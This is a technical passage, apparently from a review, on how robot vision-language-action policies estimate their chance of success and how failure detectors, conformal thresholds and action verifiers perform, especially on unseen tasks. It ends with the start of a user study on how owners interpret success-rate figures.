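This number measures how sure the model is of its next movement, and training does not link it to whether the task succeeds. Zollo and Zemel argue that the two should be related, because a policy in a familiar situation tends both to be sure of its next movement and to succeed. They tested this in simulation on 22 combinations of a model and a group of LIBERO tasks, with 500 attempts for each. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration tended to be better where the success rate was higher. UniVLA and NORA, which encode their movements in a more compressed form, showed no clear pattern.

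Averaging over different wordings of the instruction improved the estimates:

1. A language model writes 20 rewordings of the instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup".
2. The VLA calculates its next movement and the corresponding self-estimate for each rewording.
3. The system averages the 20 estimates and discards the movements. The robot carries out the task using the original instruction.

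Averaging the estimate over rewordings of the instruction reduced calibration error in five of six tests, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. Averaging cancels out the effect of word choice on the estimate, which is a drawback when word choice also affects whether the robot succeeds. For example, "close the toilet" and "close the white lid of the toilet" would get similar estimates, although they had opposite results in the Pennsylvania kitchen.

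Another remedy is Platt scaling, which converts a raw score into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}$$

The researcher chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit a set of attempts with known outcomes. If the raw score is unrelated to success, the fitted $\alpha$ is close to 0, and every attempt gets roughly the average success rate. Platt scaling can therefore make a useless score look well calibrated. Zollo and Zemel found that some parts of the movement had up to twice the calibration error of others. Fitting a separate curve for each part, instead of a single curve for all of them, reduced the overall error by almost 20% in some cases.

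All the models in the study were fine-tuned on the tasks they were tested on, so the study does not show how accurate the estimates would be on new tasks. The method also does not work for VLAs such as π0.5 that use flow matching, which refines random numbers into a movement without calculating a probability for each possible value.

### Familiarity of the model's internal state

VLAConf works with both kinds of VLA because it uses the model's internal representation of the scene and the instruction. It assumes that the robot is more likely to succeed when this representation resembles those from successful demonstrations. Before the robot starts, the estimate takes three steps:

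1. The VLA processes the first images and the instruction. The system averages the resulting internal values, separately for the images and the words, and combines them with the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A small extra network turns this into an unfamiliarity score.
3. Platt scaling converts the score into a probability of success.

The extra network learns familiarity by trying to predict random numbers. Huang and colleagues give every moment of every successful demonstration its own list of 64 labels, each +1 or −1 at random. They then train the network to predict the labels from the VLA's internal representation. If a situation occurs only once in the demonstrations, the network can memorise its labels. If it occurs $n$ times, each time with different labels, the best the network can do is to predict their average:

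$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} c_r \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{64}\lVert q\rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $c_r$ is the list of labels for the $r$-th occurrence. The positive and negative labels tend to cancel out, so the network's outputs get smaller as a situation becomes more common. The average squared output is 1 for a situation that occurs once, 0.25 for one that occurs four times and 0.01 for one that occurs 100 times. The network also receives the current step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot has lifted something.

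The formula does not cover situations that never occur in the demonstrations, which matter most to an owner with an unusual request. In such a situation, the output depends on how the network happens to generalise, and it could be small, which would make the situation look familiar.

### Comparing VLAConf with an ordinary success rate

Huang and colleagues report Brier scores for estimates made before the robot moved, but they do not compare them with the simplest alternative, which is to always state the average success rate $p$. This gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which we can calculate from their published success rates. The last column below shows this score, calculated for each group of tasks or type of change and then averaged.

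| Test | VLAConf, before the start | Always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | 0.161 | 0.163 |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 0.145 | 0.143 |

Before the robot moved, VLAConf's estimates were about as accurate as always stating the success rate, so they gave almost no information about which attempts would fail. The other methods did no better. On LIBERO with OpenVLA-OFT, the probabilities of the next movement scored 0.222, and averaging over rewordings followed by Platt scaling scored 0.170 (lower is better). Always stating the success rate would have scored 0.167 on the same attempts.

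The evidence that VLAConf works under altered conditions also depends on labelled trials. For each altered suite, the researchers refitted the Platt scaling to attempts from that suite whose outcomes were known. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed goals, π0.5 succeeded in only 3.5% of attempts, and VLAConf's Brier score before the start was a low 0.034, the same score as always stating 3.5% would have given. Someone without those labelled trials might have kept stating 91%, the success rate on the ordinary tasks, and scored about 0.80. The researchers do not report how VLAConf would have done with its original scaling, which an owner with an untested task would have to use.

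The tests on a real robot arm had a similar result. The Brier scores for VLAConf are from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from its success counts. The pooled rate is the success rate across all three tasks, 76%.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Stating the task's own rate | Stating the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
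| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.156 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 | 0.318 |

On every task, VLAConf scored worse than always predicting that task's success rate would have. On the towel task, always predicting 50% would also have scored better. Matching the success rate is a demanding standard, because nobody knows the exact rate in advance. But predicting the rate measured in $n$ earlier trials has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)(1+1/n)$, where $p$ is the true success rate, so about 12 earlier trials of each task would have been enough to match VLAConf's average score of 0.160.

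VLAConf beat the pooled rate, clearly for the cup and the towel and barely for the duck. It may therefore distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, which is what an owner needs. But Huang and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the scaling to each real task separately. If they did, the labelled trials could explain this advantage too.

The stronger results from halfway through an attempt may also be too favourable. The researchers located the halfway point using the length of the finished attempt, which they acknowledge is not available while the robot is still working. Failed attempts usually continue until a time limit, so their halfway points tend to come later. VLAConf receives the step number and uses the highest unfamiliarity score so far, so a later halfway point could raise the score even if nothing had gone wrong.

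### Using a self-estimate to bring in an expert

Huang and colleagues also tested whether VLAConf could be used to decide when a robot needs help. In 300 simulated attempts at LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5 could hand control to a stronger policy for up to four action chunks before taking it back. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of attempts. Success rose to 94.7% when VLAConf was used to choose the 10% of attempts that got help, and to 89.7% when a random 9% got help.

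More help did not improve the result. The success rate was 92.0% with help in 30% of attempts and 92.3% with help in all of them, although the stronger policy succeeded 97.7% of the time when it worked alone. Handing control back partway through may itself cause failures. DeepSVDD, an older measure of familiarity, reached 93.0% with help in 10% of attempts, and the difference from VLAConf could easily be due to chance.

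The researchers chose the attempts by ranking recordings of complete, unassisted runs. A real robot would have to decide without knowing how the rest of the attempt would go.

### Planners that ask when several actions are plausible

A robot may also fail because it has misunderstood the request. If an owner says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic, the robot should check which one the owner means. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that does this for robots with a language model as planner:

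1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and the request, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The system removes every option with a confidence below a threshold.
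4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The letters make the options' probabilities comparable. If the system used the probability of each full sentence instead, longer descriptions would tend to have lower probabilities just because they have more words.

KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The researchers collect $N$ example scenarios and label the right option in each. They give each scenario the score $\kappa_i = 1 - f_i$, where $f_i$ is the model's confidence in the right option. To keep the right option at least $1-\epsilon$ of the time, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take $\hat q$, the score in position

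$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

In a new scenario, the system keeps every option whose confidence is at least $1-\hat q$. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, $\hat q$ is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps every option whose confidence is at least 20%.

This works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores, so it has at least an 85% chance of scoring no higher than the 341st example. If it does, the right option stays on the list. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have collected. For plans with several steps, they score each example by the model's lowest confidence in a right option at any step.

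A language model with poor confidence estimates made the robot ask for help more often, but the robot still met the target error rate. It needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2. Another method tested, in which the language model declared itself "certain" or "uncertain", gave the user no way to set the error rate.

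The guarantee requires the new scenario to come from the same distribution as the examples, so a household that has labelled 400 ordinary requests cannot rely on it for an unusual one. Even for ordinary requests, it applies only to the average across all of them. The overall rate could be 85% even if the right option remained on the list for 95% of requests about cups and only 50% of those about vases.

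The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen tests with a real robot, KnowNo arrived at a right plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%, so about one in eight right plans failed when the robot carried them out. Ren and colleagues say that the guarantee assumes the robot can perform the chosen action, the text describes the scene correctly and the person answers truthfully. A clear request to put a vase on the shelf would give KnowNo no reason to ask for help, even if the robot were likely to drop the vase.

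### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A VLA can assign a high probability to its next movement and still be doing the wrong task. The LIBERO models that reached for the alphabet soup when asked for the tomato sauce may have done this, because every demonstration in that scene showed the same movement. A measure of familiarity could easily miss the mistake too, since the scene was familiar.

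Calculating the movement several times from different random numbers does not reliably reveal the problem. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested this with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, using disagreement between the calculated movements as a warning sign. When the objects in LIBERO's Object group had been moved, π0.5 succeeded in only 21% of attempts. The failure AUROC was 0.484, no better than guessing, even though the method could monitor the whole attempt.

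A robot's confidence in its next movement can also stay high after the task has become impossible, for example after it has knocked over a bottle. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's confidence estimates became less reliable near the end of an attempt.

Other causes of failure, such as an object's weight, are not visible at the start. For example, a smooth vase may not slip until the robot lifts it. A self-estimate can account for such problems only if the model has learned how often they occur with similar objects.

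### Estimates without labelled trials

Several recent methods for flow-matching models need no record of the robot's successes and failures. They try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data and shrinks with more relevant data. A robot's actions can also vary because a task has several good solutions, and more data doesn't necessarily remove that variation. For example, a robot that reaches around a bottle to the left in half its attempts and to the right in the rest may be fully competent.

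Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in different random orders. Where the data determine the right movement, the copies should agree. Where the data leave it open, they may learn different things. At each stage of turning random numbers into a movement, a copy calculates a "velocity", the direction in which to change the numbers. The researchers measure the disagreement between the two velocities, $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$:

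$$D \approx \frac{1}{N_s}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=0}^{N_s-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\Big\lVert v^{(1)}_{s_\ell}(x_{s_\ell}) - v^{(2)}_{s_\ell}(x_{s_\ell})\Big\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_{s_\ell}$ is the partly refined movement, $N_s$ is the number of stages, and $s_\ell$ rises from 0 towards 1, so later disagreements count for more. The average is over different random starting numbers. The final score also averages the results of following each of the two copies.

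The researchers calculated this score from the first images of ten long LIBERO tasks and compared it with the policies' success rates. Tasks with higher disagreement tended to have lower success rates, with rank correlations of −0.71 for SmolVLA, −0.53 for X-VLA and −0.44 for FastWAM, a world action model. The variability of a single policy's movements was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.31 for SmolVLA. These scores rank tasks but do not give a probability of success. Römer and colleagues also warn that some tasks look simple but are hard for the policy, for instance because they involve complicated contact between objects.

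Training a second copy of a large model takes a lot of computing. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) get similar results from one policy by measuring how far its internal representation of a new scene is from its representations of the demonstrations. They use the variance formula of the Gaussian process from active testing, so they need no record of outcomes. The value is close to 0 for a familiar scene and close to 1 for one unlike any demonstration. Checking 500 starting scenes this way took less than a minute of computing, while measuring the disagreement between two copies took 39 minutes.

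The experiment comes close to testing the method on untried tasks. At the start, SmolVLA had demonstrations for only three of the ten target tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven. The method clearly separated the two groups without any labelled trials.

But the number of demonstrations of each task predicted success at least as well. Averaged over two stages of training, its rank correlation with success was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best version of the method. An owner could learn a lot by asking the developer whether the training data included the task. The count cannot rank two tasks that both have no demonstrations. The familiarity score might be able to, but the experiment could not show this because SmolVLA failed at nearly all such tasks. The test would be more informative with a model such as π0.7, which succeeds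 at some unseen tasks and fails at others.

The methods were also poor at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail. After SmolVLA was given more demonstrations, the best methods had a failure AUROC within a task of between 0.54 and 0.61. This was partly because the same starting scene often led to success on one attempt and failure on another. Such differences accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes, and no estimate from the first images could predict them. The best possible self-estimate for such a scene would be about 50%.

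As with RoboART, an input can be unfamiliar without making the robot more likely to fail. Keller and colleagues found that a version of their method that examines only the instruction detected strong rewordings perfectly, but a reworded request is not necessarily harder for the robot.

Other researchers build uncertainty into the calculation of the movement. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) describes how to carry uncertainty about a single model's weights through each stage of that calculation. *LM-X* (2026) trains a VLA to output a variance with each movement, but states that this variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify safety in unfamiliar situations.

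None of these studies tests whether a stated probability stays calibrated on tasks with neither demonstrations nor labelled trials. A developer could test this by fitting the Platt scaling on some tasks and checking the probabilities on others. The tasks used for checking would need to include some where the robot usually succeeds and some where it usually fails. Otherwise, always stating the average success rate could score well.

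## Detecting failure during the attempt

An estimate made before the robot moves cannot account for what happens afterwards, such as the gripper closing just beside a handle. One attempt may succeed and the next may fail from the same starting scene, as happened with SmolVLA.

A failure detector is a program that monitors an attempt and raises an alarm when the robot is likely to fail, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. A vision-language model can do this using camera footage, but Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) note in *FailureSpot* that such a model generally recognises a failure only once it is visible, and that running a large model at every step takes a lot of computing. Most of the detectors described here instead use numbers the policy has already calculated, such as its planned movements or its internal representation of the scene. They add a few milliseconds at most.

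### How a score becomes an alarm

At each step $t$ of the attempt, the detector calculates a score $s_t$, which is higher when failure seems more likely. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\delta_t$. The threshold often varies with time, because a score that is normal while the robot is closing its gripper on a cup may be a bad sign while it is still reaching. A developer can set such a threshold in four steps:

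1. Run the robot on familiar tasks and set aside some successful attempts that the detector was not trained on.
2. Calculate the detector's scores throughout these attempts.
3. For each moment, take the average score $\mu_t$ and add a margin $h_t$, which is wider at moments when successful attempts differ more.
4. Scale the margins so that a new successful attempt will stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability $1-\alpha$.

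The threshold is then

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

If the developer chooses $\alpha = 0.1$, at most one successful attempt in ten should cause a false alarm. This is a form of conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses to determine when a robot should ask for help. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

A stricter limit on false alarms also requires more successful attempts. A simpler method uses one constant threshold, based on the highest score in each successful attempt. With $n$ successes, the lowest false-alarm limit it can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, which is about 7% for 13 successes. Guaranteeing a 5% limit requires 19 successes.

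### Learning from successes and failures

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise failing attempts from a VLA's internal features. They labelled each attempt only as a success or a failure. Training raises the network's failure scores throughout failed attempts and lowers them throughout successful ones. One version scores each moment separately and adds up the results. The other is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier moments.

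The idea came from simulation, where π0-FAST's internal features ended up in the same region when it failed at different LIBERO tasks. Gu and colleagues call this region the "failure zone". In one attempt, the features moved into it when the robot dropped a pot. If failures produce similar features whatever the task, a detector trained on some tasks should also work on others.

To test this, the researchers withheld some tasks from the detector. These "unseen" tasks were new to the detector, but not necessarily to the policy. In the LIBERO tests, for example, the policies had been fine-tuned on all the tasks. An owner's request may be new to both, which is probably harder.

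LIBERO ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failed attempts run until a time limit, so a detector could identify every failure by its length alone. To prevent this, the researchers cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest one.

Averaged over four simulated tests, the version that adds up its scores had a failure AUROC of 0.81 on seen tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones. (An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

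The results on a real robot were much weaker. The researchers ran π0-FAST-DROID on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. They trained the detector on ten tasks and tested it on the other three, using five random splits. The AUROC was 0.87 on seen tasks and 0.64 on unseen ones. This means that when a failure and a success on unseen tasks were compared, the detector gave the success the higher failure score more than a third of the time.

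Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly failed in the same way, with its movements becoming unstable and the arm swinging out of view. A detector can easily recognise this on any task.

### Learning from successes only

Collecting examples of failure can be expensive or dangerous, so some detectors are trained only on successful attempts and flag departures from them. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 study, compared several detectors of this kind. The best ones used a network to model the distribution of the robot's observations in successful attempts. Their warning score rises when the current observation would be improbable in a successful attempt.

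FAIL-Detect tested only policies trained for a single task, where an unusual observation often means the robot is failing. A robot foundation model regularly faces new tasks, and everything about a new task may look unusual even when the robot is doing well. Gu and colleagues adapted LogpZO, one of FAIL-Detect's best methods, to their real-robot recordings by fitting one model to successes and another to failures. The adapted version had an AUROC of 0.64 on seen tasks and 0.52 on unseen ones. Because it also learned from failures, these results do not directly test the original method.

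### Predictions that agree from one moment to the next

A detector can also predict the chance of success continuously during the attempt. Ordinary training compares every prediction with the final result, which can be misleading. If a robot grasps a cup badly but succeeds by luck, training treats the bad grasp as a sign of success.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, instead train each prediction to agree with the one that follows it. Only the last prediction is compared with the result. For an attempt with $T$ steps, training minimises

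$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2$$

where $h_t$ is the record of the attempt up to step $t$, $f$ is the predicted chance of success, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. During each update, the computer holds the later prediction fixed and adjusts the earlier one towards it.

Suppose robots holding a cup securely go on to succeed 90% of the time. If a robot grasps the cup securely but then fails, ordinary training lowers the predictions for the whole attempt. Temporal difference training still moves the prediction just before the grasp towards 90%, because the grasp went well. Reinforcement learning has long used temporal difference training to estimate how well a situation is likely to turn out.

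Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied it to SAFE's real-robot recordings. For the recurrent network, the AUROC on unseen tasks rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the Brier score improved from 0.288 to 0.215 (lower is better). Half of the recorded attempts succeeded, and always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. On unseen tasks, the ordinary predictions scored worse than that, and the new ones scored somewhat better.

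The method did not help every detector. With a simpler network that scores each moment separately, it lowered the AUROC on the unseen real tasks from 0.59 to 0.51. A predictor trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO failed to transfer to OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, where its AUROC was only 0.54.

### Plans that keep changing

A policy's planned movements can help detect failure even without examples of past failures. If a robot plans 50 commands but executes only 25 before planning again, the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one. A large difference between them may be a sign that the policy is failing.

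Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure this difference in the planned position of the robot's hand:

$$\frac{1}{3(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d^t}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\big|a^{t-1}_{R+i,d}-a^t_{i,d}\big|$$

Here $H$ is the number of commands in a plan, $R$ is the number executed before the next plan, and $a^t_{i,d}$ is the position in direction $d$ after command $i$ of plan $t$. The formula divides by $v_d^t$, the distance covered in that direction, because a mismatch of 1 cm matters more when inserting a plug than when reaching across a table. A single change of plan can be reasonable, so the detector averages the result over time and responds mainly to repeated changes.

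VLA-FAIL combines this with a measure of how far the policy's internal features are from those in its fine-tuning data, and raises an alarm if either is too high. Changing plans are a good sign of fast, jerky motion, while unusual features are often better for detecting when the robot keeps repeating the same action. Adding both measures to π0.5 increased the time to plan a movement from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

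VLA-FAIL often performed as well as much slower methods on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus. But the policies had been fine-tuned for these tasks, so the results do not show how well VLA-FAIL would work on a new task.

Gu and colleagues did use unseen tasks to test a simpler measure of changing plans. It needs no training, so it cannot overfit to training tasks. In simulation, its AUROC was 0.74 on both seen and unseen tasks, but on the real robot it was worse than guessing. The table compares it with the other detectors on the same real-robot recordings.

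| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up its scores | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network with temporal difference training | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| LogpZO, adapted from FAIL-Detect | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Changing plans | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The temporal difference result comes from a separate study that used different random splits. Its lead over SAFE on unseen tasks is small compared with the variation in SAFE's result, which was about 6 points from one split to another.

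A policy's plans can also be consistent when it is failing. Ma and colleagues found three common patterns in failed attempts: repeating an action that does not work, nearly stopping, and making large movements that achieve nothing. Successive plans may agree closely in the first two cases. The typical failure also differed between policies, as π0 kept trying to grasp, π0-FAST swung its arm about, and OpenVLA froze. A detector that works for one policy may therefore need retraining for another.

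### Finding the moment when a failure begins

SAFE's training labels mark every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, even if the robot did well for the first ten seconds. Ma and colleagues consider this a source of error. They watched the recordings and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong. To save effort, they first trained their detector, FailureSpot, on rough labels calculated from the planned movements, then hand-labelled only the attempts whose predictions were most uncertain.

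They trained it on three LIBERO tasks and tested it on seven others. The table gives one version's AUROC for predicting whether an attempt will end in failure and for detecting whether the robot is failing at a given moment.

| Policy | Whole attempt, seen | Whole attempt, unseen | Each moment, seen | Each moment, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| π0-FAST | 0.908 | 0.826 | 0.812 | 0.858 |
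| OpenVLA | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.745 | 0.630 |

The results for π0 are impressive for a detector trained on only three tasks, but for OpenVLA the detector did not predict which attempts would fail, even on seen tasks. The figures for individual moments may overstate how well the method works. Only failed attempts last until the time limit, so elapsed time alone would do better than chance on this measure.

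The hand-made labels were essential. With the rough labels alone, the AUROC for moments in π0's unseen tasks was 0.31, well below chance, probably because π0's repeated grasps look consistent from one plan to the next.

### Predicting and naming failures on unseen tasks

An alarm is most useful if it comes before the failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector called VLA-TuG to predict failures. They use only the part of a failed attempt before the mistake, and label all of it as a warning. Ma and colleagues would label the same moments as normal, because their detector is meant to locate failures rather than predict them.

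The researchers used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to label the time and type of each failure in the recordings. They measured the share of failures that the detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20%.

| Test | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% |
| Simulation, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0% | 47.0% |
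| Simulation, a new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot, a new task | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The simulated tests used GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, on the LIBERO-X suite. For the real tests, the researchers fine-tuned GR00T on eight tasks and recorded 399 attempts, of which 254 failed. They withheld one task at a time from the detector. The result on unseen real tasks was barely better than random alarms and varied by about 12 points between splits. SAFE's recurrent version performed about the same, at 25.1%.

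VLA-TuG also predicts the likely type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object. This could help a robot choose a response, since it can often retry a missed grasp but may need a person's help after it knocks something over. On the real robot, the detector identified the correct type 54.3% of the time on seen tasks and 21.7% on unseen ones. Random guessing among the five types would be correct 20% of the time.

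These figures weight each type of failure equally and pool the results of all the held-out tasks. When the researchers instead averaged accuracy over the splits, it was no lower on unseen tasks (61.5%) than on seen ones (57.9%). But the unseen figure varied by 44 points between splits, and more than half of the real failures were missed grasps, so a detector could often be right by naming the most common type.

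Mistimed alarms do not explain the poor result. When the researchers gave the detector the true time of each failure, its accuracy rose to 68.4% on seen tasks but fell to 12.1% on unseen ones. Naming failures in unseen tasks went slightly better in simulation, where accuracy fell from 33.6% to 20.3% for a new skill. Guessing would score 14.3%.

### How many alarms are false

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful attempts. The table shows what happens in 100 attempts at a task the robot usually completes and in 100 attempts at one it often fails.

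| | 10 attempts fail | 60 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm | 8 | 48 |
| Successes with a false alarm | 18 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 69% | 14% |
| Failures without an alarm | 2 | 12 |
| Share of attempts without an alarm that fail | 3% | 27% |

On the reliable task, more than two-thirds of the alarms are false, so an owner may start to ignore them. On the unreliable task, most alarms are correct, but more than a quarter of the attempts without an alarm still fail.

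In general, if a share $r$ of attempts fail, the detector catches a share $d$ of the failures, and a share $f$ of successes cause a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d+(1-r)\,f}$$

If 10% of attempts fail and a detector catches 80% of those failures, it can raise false alarms in at most about 9% of successful attempts for half of its alarms to be correct.

For a new task, the owner does not know $r$, the number that all the earlier methods try to estimate. The other two rates can also get worse. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a time-varying threshold in simulation with a false-alarm limit of 20%. On seen tasks, it caught 54% of failures in time and raised false alarms in 18% of successes. On unseen tasks, the figures were 47% and 31%. If 10% of attempts failed, the share of alarms that were false would rise from about 75% to 85%, not counting alarms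 that came too late.

### Why a threshold from known tasks fails on new ones

Like KnowNo's guarantee, the limit on false alarms holds only for attempts of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. A new task breaks this condition. For example, if the threshold was set on attempts to open a drawer, the detector may give higher scores to attempts to open a waffle iron simply because the waffle iron is unfamiliar. It could then raise a false alarm during a successful attempt.

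A threshold that varies with time can also be poorly timed for tasks longer than those used to set it. It may be higher at the third second because the robot was usually grasping something then, but on a longer task the grasp may come at the eighth second, when the threshold is lower again. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because the length of attempts varied so much in one of their tasks.

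In tests of SAFE on unseen tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of five settings, including the real robot. When Podolinsky and colleagues set a looser limit of 40% in simulation, the time-varying threshold produced false alarm rates of 39% on seen tasks and 74% on unseen ones.

The researchers' own method is more cautious. It selects a threshold only if the recorded attempts provide enough evidence that the threshold meets two limits, one on false alarms and one on failures missed or caught too late. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, it found a threshold in seven of 14 simulated runs. In five of those seven, false alarms also stayed within the limit on unseen tasks. This is better than the time-varying threshold, which kept false alarms within the limit in three of 14 runs, but the limit is no longer guaranteed on unseen tasks.

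An owner could restore the guarantee by using successful attempts at the new task to set the threshold. For a limit of 5%, the constant-threshold method would need at least 19 successes. Collecting them would mean testing the robot on the task, which would also give the owner a reasonable estimate of its success rate.

### Failures that leave no time to react

Even a correct alarm may come too late. A vase that slips from a gripper 80 cm above the floor lands about 0.4 seconds later. π0.7 typically executes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of movement before it switches to a new plan, so the vase could hit the floor before a detector has another set of features to check. Stopping the arm would not save a falling vase, so the alarm would have to come while the gripper still held it, even if poorly. In one of SAFE's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the object had slipped out.

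Other failures leave more time to step in. In the real-robot tests of VLA-TuG, 57% of failures were missed or insecure grasps, and in another 12% the robot got stuck. A person can often prevent damage after these failures. Some failures can be predicted from the start. In one simulated test with π0-FAST, SAFE flagged about 40% of the failures after the first step.

A slow failure can still go undetected if nothing looks wrong. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. The LIBERO models that reached for the soup instead of the tomato sauce could be an example. In the LIBERO-X tests, acting on the wrong object was the most common type of failure, at 37%. Gu and colleagues found that attempts that run out of time are also hard to detect, because the robot seems to be on track until the end.

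### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

An action verifier judges each planned movement before the robot carries it out, so in principle it can prevent fast failures. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, describe one that works like this:

1. The VLA proposes a short sequence of movements.
2. The verifier processes the proposal together with the instruction, the camera images and the robot's joint positions, and estimates whether the movements are good enough.
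3. If they are, the robot carries them out. If not, the VLA proposes another sequence, up to a set number of tries.

The verifier learns from simulated attempts. Another network estimates how much each sequence of movements improved the robot's chance of success, and the researchers subtract a penalty from that estimate if the robot collided with something or dropped an object shortly afterward. The verifier can therefore learn that a movement is risky even if the damage comes a few steps later.

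On four groups of LIBERO tasks, the verifier raised the average success rate of the VLA RynnVLA-002 from 30.8% to 37.6%. Most attempts still failed, although the verifier accepted only 2% of bad movements in a separate test. Rejecting a bad movement helps only if the policy can produce a better one.

Each check took about 184 milliseconds. For a robot that replans every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, that is between a third and three-fifths of the available time, not counting the time to generate any new proposals. A robot that waits for the verifier would move more slowly or less smoothly.

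A success predictor can also choose between several proposed movements. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had OpenVLA propose ten movements at each step, simulated the result of each, and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three LIBERO tasks that the predictor had not seen, OpenVLA succeeded in 55% of attempts when the predictor was trained with temporal difference learning and 50% when it was trained in the ordinary way. The method needs a simulator during the attempt. A real robot would need a world model instead, and world models still have difficulty with small contacts, such as those that determine whether a vase slips.

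## How users interpret success rates and robot estimates

Owners have to interpret the estimates they are given, and most owners are not roboticists. Sheidlower and colleagues studied how ordinary people use such figures. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or who kept misreporting the figures on the screen. Of the remaining 101, 74 had little or no experience with robots.

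### Four kinds of information about 16 tasks

Each participant judged the 16 tasks that the researchers had collected from published evaluations. For each task, the screen showed a request, a photograph of the robot about to start, and a box with up to four kinds of information. The table below shows what the box could contain for a request to move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The last column gives the share of participants who agreed at the end of the study that each kind of information was useful.

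| Kind of information | Example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot estimates that it will succeed one time in five | 79% |
| Estimated failure | It may try to pick up something other than the tea | 63% |
| Success rate on a related task | It moved a can of soup to the refrigerator four times out of five | 84% |
| Failure on a related task | It grasped the can and then stopped | 71% |

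Every participant saw all 16 combinations, from an empty box to all four kinds, randomly paired with the tasks. They rated statements such as "I trust the robot to do the task on its own" and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The chance that the video showed a success equaled the robot's real success rate on that task.

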